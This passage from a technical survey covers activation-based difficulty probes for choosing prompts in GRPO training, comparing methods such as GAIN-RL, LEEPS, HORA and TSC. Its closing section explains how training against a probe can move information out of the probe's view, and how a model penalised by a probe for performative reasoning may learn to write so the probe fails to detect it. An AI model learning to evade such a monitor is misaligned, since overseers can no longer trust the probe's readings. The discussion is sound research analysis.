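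BatchTopK is still in regular use. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE it trains. None of these later papers tests whether adding complexity scores improves a rule that doesn't use labels.

SoftSAE offers a direct way to test whether complex texts need more features. Stępień and colleagues report that it assigns more features to texts that require more context and knowledge, but they support this with selected examples. Researchers could run SoftSAE on the passages that GPT-4.1-mini scored and correlate its values of k with those scores. A strong correlation would support the idea, and would also mean that an SAE can learn to adjust k without a complexity probe.

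## Difficulty probes in reinforcement learning

Unlike AdaptiveK, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. How much the model learns from a prompt depends on how often it already answers that prompt correctly. A probe could in principle identify useful prompts before the model answers them. Researchers have tried several signals from activations for this purpose, but none of the studies below chooses prompts with a linear difficulty probe.

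### Why GRPO depends on success rates

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. For each prompt, the model samples a group of G answers, and the program gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.62 and each wrong one −0.54. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

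For a prompt with success rate p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, the chances are:

| Success rate | Chance of no learning signal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 5.8% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% |

Very easy and very hard prompts therefore mostly waste computation. It is less clear how close to 0.5 a prompt's pass rate should be. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that the squared advantages add up to G − 1 in every group of G answers with mixed results, whether one of eight answers is correct or four. By that measure, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.7 is almost as useful as one at 0.5. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) adds up the absolute advantages instead, which gives 7.5 when four of eight answers are correct but only 4.9 when one is.

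When Koyluoglu had Qwen3-1.7B, before any further training, answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each, the answers to 51.4% of the problems were all correct or all wrong. Such groups give GRPO no learning signal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more until the batch is full. This works, but generating the discarded answers takes as much computation as generating the others. To predict which problems to skip, a probe would need only the activations from reading the prompt.

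### Refitting probes during a training run

Lugoloobi and Russell tracked their difficulty probes through one GRPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems from the hardest three of the five difficulty levels. After every step, they saved the model and fitted new probes to the human AMC labels and the model-derived GSM8K labels. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

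The AMC probes held steady or improved, particularly in the middle layers, while the GSM8K probes' scores fell by up to half in some early and middle layers. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies a stable signal of human difficulty, while difficulty estimates derived from models become misaligned as the trained model improves.

They also tested whether probe scores and accuracy move together. Since both change over the run, they removed the linear trend over training steps from each and regressed the accuracy residuals on the probe-score residuals. The slope was +6.66 for AMC (p < 0.001) and −0.63 for GSM8K (p = 0.022). The sizes of the slopes aren't comparable, because a slope also depends on how much the probe score varies. If the regression used 67 checkpoints, the GSM8K p-value implies that the probe score explains only about 8% of the residual variation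 in accuracy.

These p-values are probably too small, because consecutive checkpoints differ by a single update and so aren't independent. If the residuals at neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of 0.8 in both series, the 67 checkpoints would provide about as much evidence as 15 independent ones, and the GSM8K slope would no longer be significant.

Removing a linear trend leaves any curvature in the data, and accuracy was not linear because it peaked well before the end. Suppose accuracy and the AMC score both rose quickly and then levelled off, while the GSM8K score fell quickly and then levelled off. The regression would give a positive slope for AMC and a negative one for GSM8K, even if neither probe had anything to do with accuracy. Lugoloobi and Russell had enough memory to track only one random seed. With several, they could have checked whether runs with better AMC probes at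 a given step also had higher accuracy at that step.

The training problems may also explain the contrast between the two datasets. They came from MATH, whose problems resemble those in AMC much more than the short word problems in GSM8K, so training may have preserved distinctions among contest problems at the expense of other distinctions.

Neither set of labels measures difficulty for the model being trained. Both stay fixed while that model's success rates rise, so the study doesn't show whether the information GRPO needs becomes easier or harder to decode. The study also refits the probe at every checkpoint, so it doesn't test whether an old probe still works. Applying the probe from before training to each later checkpoint would show how quickly it loses accuracy.

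### Ordering prompts by the angles between activations

*Angles Don't Lie* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) orders training prompts by how closely the activations of their tokens point in the same direction. Its method, GAIN-RL, averages the cosine similarity between the last-layer activations of all pairs of question tokens, then adds the average similarity between the question tokens and the fixed instructions and examples that precede them. Training starts with the highest-scoring prompts and moves down the list, faster when the model answers more of the current prompts correctly. Scoring about 7,000 GSM8K problems with a half-billion-parameter model took less than ten minutes on one GPU.

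The argument for this ordering starts from the size of the gradient for a weight matrix W:

‖∇W‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ cos θᵢⱼ (δᵢ · δⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the activation of token i, θᵢⱼ is the angle between the activations of tokens i and j, and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss at token i's output. Smaller angles can make the gradient larger. But GRPO computes its loss on the answer's tokens, and GAIN-RL measures angles in the question, so the formula doesn't directly justify the ordering. The better evidence is that Qwen2.5-0.5B learned the GSM8K questions with high similarity first.

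The table compares GAIN-RL with plain GRPO and with AdaRFT, which uses difficulty scores fixed in advance and adjusts the target difficulty to the model's accuracy. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics benchmarks after 200 epochs.

| Model | GRPO | AdaRFT | GAIN-RL | Epochs for GAIN-RL to match GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.5% | 41.1% | 42.6% | 80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.8% | 27.2% | 28.5% | 80 |
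| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.9% | 43.6% | 46.0% | 70 |

(These averages come from the six separate scores. Two of the averages printed in the paper, 39.95% and 46.33%, don't match them.)

GAIN-RL reaches GRPO's final accuracy with 60% to 65% fewer epochs, which is a large saving if the result holds. It is less clear what the angles measure. The average over question tokens includes each token paired with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1. If different tokens have an average similarity of 0.5, a 20-token question scores 0.525 and a 100-token question scores 0.505. So GAIN-RL may partly be putting short questions first, and the main experiments don't test ordering by length.

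### Estimating success from similar prompts

*LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a difficulty probe. It estimates a prompt's success rate from the results on up to 64 prompts with similar activations at the last token. If three such prompts have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and success rates of 0.5, 0.75 and 0, the estimate is the average success rate weighted by similarity, 0.525. The predictor is nonlinear, but it has the right target, which is how often the model in training succeeds.

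LEEPS fills part of each batch with prompts that recently gave mixed results. It uses the neighbours only to choose among prompts that the model hasn't tried, or whose last answers were all correct or all wrong. The table compares it with MoPPS and DPS, which predict a prompt's usefulness from past results, and with DAPO's dynamic sampling. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

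| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, uniform choice | 37.0 | 45.2 | 22.6 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0 | 45.6 | 24.2 |
| MoPPS | 38.0 | 45.8 | 23.1 |
| DPS | 38.2 | 45.8 | 22.9 |
| LEEPS | 39.2 | 47.5 | 24.3 |
| LEEPS, random choice of uncertain prompts | 37.5 | 45.9 | not reported |

Dynamic sampling generated 2.1 to 3.8 times as many answers as the other methods. LEEPS also learned faster than plain GRPO. On the smaller Qwen model, it needed 270 steps to reach the score GRPO reached after 520. On the larger model, it passed GRPO's best score at step 150, compared with step 270.

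The last row of the table is the most informative because it removes only the activations from LEEPS. Scores fall by about 1.7 points on both Qwen models, which eliminates the method's advantage over DPS. The activations seem to help, but Liang and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its benchmark score, so gaps of a point or two could partly be luck. They also compared the neighbours only with random choice, and neighbours found with an ordinary text-embedding model might have worked just as well.

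Activations may hold useful information besides difficulty. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) use activations to sort prompts into a tree of problem types, and favour the branches with the most varied rewards. They argue that choosing prompts by difficulty alone can leave a batch with too few kinds of problem.

### A linear probe in the training loop

In *Where to Spend Rollouts*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe for success rate during reinforcement learning to decide how many answers to sample for each prompt. Their method, HORA, first samples eight answers to every prompt in the batch. It then distributes the remaining answers, an average of 24 per prompt, to maximise the expected number of prompts that get at least one more correct answer.

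HORA estimates each success rate by combining the eight results with a prior worth two more answers, one correct and one wrong. In side experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers replaced this fixed prior with a probe's prediction. For a prompt with no correct answers out of eight, the fixed prior gives an estimated success rate of 0.10. If the prior keeps the same weight, a prediction of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.02, and a prediction of 0.9 raises it to 0.18.

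The study tested a frozen probe, a probe updated on recent answers during training, and a version that also predicted how much weight to give its own estimate. All three read the original model's activations, so changes to the model couldn't distort their input. A fourth predictor used text embeddings from MPNet, a separate model, and a fifth used a more flexible statistical method.

None of the other versions clearly beat the fixed prior. On AIME 2025, the model trained with the fixed prior solved 70.0% of the 30 problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and the best of the others solved 66.7%, a difference of one problem. On MATH500, the MPNet version was slightly ahead when the number of attempts was large. These results are weak evidence about choosing prompts with a probe, because HORA already had eight fresh answers to go on, and a probe is most useful when there are none.

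### Selection by sampled success rates

Koyluoglu's method, TSC, sorts prompts into nine groups by how many of the untrained model's eight answers were correct. During training, it tracks how much rewards vary within each group and favours the groups where they vary most. On held-out problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.5% before training, 41.6% after training on uniformly chosen prompts and 42.9% with TSC. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many answers as TSC to reach the same accuracy.

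Sorting the prompts requires eight answers to each of 37,970 prompts, or about 304,000 answers, more than nine times the 32,000 in the largest training run. Researchers can reuse the sorting for later runs of the same model, but a probe could save the most computation at this step. Fitting a probe on 640 questions, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did, would take only 5,120 answers at eight per question. The probe could then estimate the success rates of the other prompts, though less accurately.

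Sha and colleagues get their first estimates from a different model. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answer 250 training problems 16 times each, and used its success rates to choose prompts for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the first ten steps, 13.8% of the groups gave no signal, compared with 37.9% when prompts were chosen uniformly. MoPPS and GRESO, which rely on the trained model's history, did no better than uniform choice this early (42.5% and 41.3%) because they had hardly any history.

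Avoiding wasted groups didn't clearly produce a better model. Over 16 runs per method, the external success rates improved MATH500 accuracy by 0.7 points over the same selector without them, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5. Combined with DAPO, they cut the number of generated answers by 10.6%, or about 875 per run, at equal accuracy. The smaller model had to generate 4,000 answers first, so the method is mainly useful when researchers reuse those answers.

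The evidence for sorting prompts from easy to hard is weaker. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent advantage over uniform sampling on deductive reasoning tasks, with either GRPO or supervised training. A difficulty probe would probably be more useful for finding prompts that the model solves only some of the time than for putting prompts in a fixed order.

### What a difficulty probe would need

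A probe for this purpose has to predict the trained model's success rate, even though difficulty for humans is easier to decode. Its predictions also have to be close to the actual rates, not just in the right order. Suppose three prompts have success rates of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9, and a probe predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95. The ranking is correct, but a selector that looks for 0.5 will choose the first prompt, which has a 66% chance of giving no signal. Spearman correlation and AUROC would miss this error because they measure only ranking.

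Predictions that are right on average can still lead to poor prompt selection. Suppose a probe predicts 0.5 for 100 prompts, and the model solves half of them 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Only 15% of the groups will have mixed results, compared with 99% if the model solved every prompt 50% of the time. Least-squares predictions are pulled towards the average, so if that average is near 0.5, a selector that picks predictions near 0.5 will tend to collect the prompts whose difficulty is least certain. Sha and colleagues avoid this by averaging the chance of a mixed group over all plausible success rates. A probe would need some measure of its uncertainty to do the same.

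The probe would also go out of date as the model trains. A prompt's success rate may rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers its chance of a mixed group from 99% to 57%. Training also changes the activations, so the probe may give a different prediction for a prompt whose success rate hasn't changed. Reading activations from a frozen copy of the original model, as HORA does, solves only the second problem.

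The first problem also affects other selectors. *CurES* (2025) resets its difficulty estimates at the start of each round of training. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) first narrows the prompts by their history, then uses the current model's entropy on each prompt to filter out those no longer useful.

Refitting a probe would take little extra compute, because training produces new success rates at every step. However, these rates cover only the prompts selected using the probe. If the probe wrongly predicts that the model will fail every geometry problem, the model never tries one, and training never produces the data needed to correct the mistake. Some prompts would therefore have to come from outside the difficulty range used for selection. In a short run, a probe that isn't refitted might be good enough, since Koyluoglu found that choosing prompts once before training recovers half to two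 thirds of TSC's gain.

Unlike a separate record for each prompt, a probe can estimate the difficulty of prompts that haven't come up yet. In Koyluoglu's runs, the average prompt came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times, so most prompts had no record. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar case for a small predictor shared across prompts, which can use a result on one prompt to improve its estimates for others.

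To show that activations are worth using, researchers would have to compare the probe with a text-only predictor fitted to the same success rates and refitted on the same schedule. They should then train models from several random seeds, using each predictor to select problems, and count the compute used for every answer sampled to make labels. If word counts or text embeddings led to the same final accuracy, the probe would be unnecessary.

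### Putting the probe in the loss

In all the methods above, a prediction affects only which prompts the model sees or how many answers it writes. The model gets its reward for correct answers and gains nothing by changing the prediction. It would be very different to add the probe's output to the model's own loss, for example to make hard problems register as easier:

L = L(GRPO) + μ(w·x + b − t)²

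Here t is the desired reading and μ is the weight on the added term. This term has a gradient along w, so training can reduce it just by moving the activations in that direction.

The probe from the example with four texts, with w = (2, 1) and b = 4.5, gives the physics abstract a complexity of 7.5. Training can lower this to 5.5 just by moving the activation from (1, 1) to (0.2, 0.6). Anything the model stores along the perpendicular direction (1, −2) is unchanged. The abstract is also exactly as complex as before, so a lower reading no longer indicates a simpler text, as it did when the researchers fitted the probe. The shift acts like permanent steering, and the steering experiments give little reason to expect it to make problems easier for the model.

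Refitting the probe might not solve this. Continued training against each new probe may move the information to directions that the next probe doesn't detect, or into a nonlinear form.

A probe can also affect the reward without passing a gradient to the model. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a frozen probe to detect performative reasoning (roughly, reasoning written for show). If an answer's average probe score reaches a threshold, its reward and advantage are set to zero. Training therefore still favours answers with low probe scores. The model may learn to reason less performatively or to write in ways that the probe fails to detect, and only a separate test of the reasoning can distinguish the two.

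When researchers choose prompts by predicted success, the model answers each selected prompt several times, so they can compare the prediction with the actual success rate at each step.
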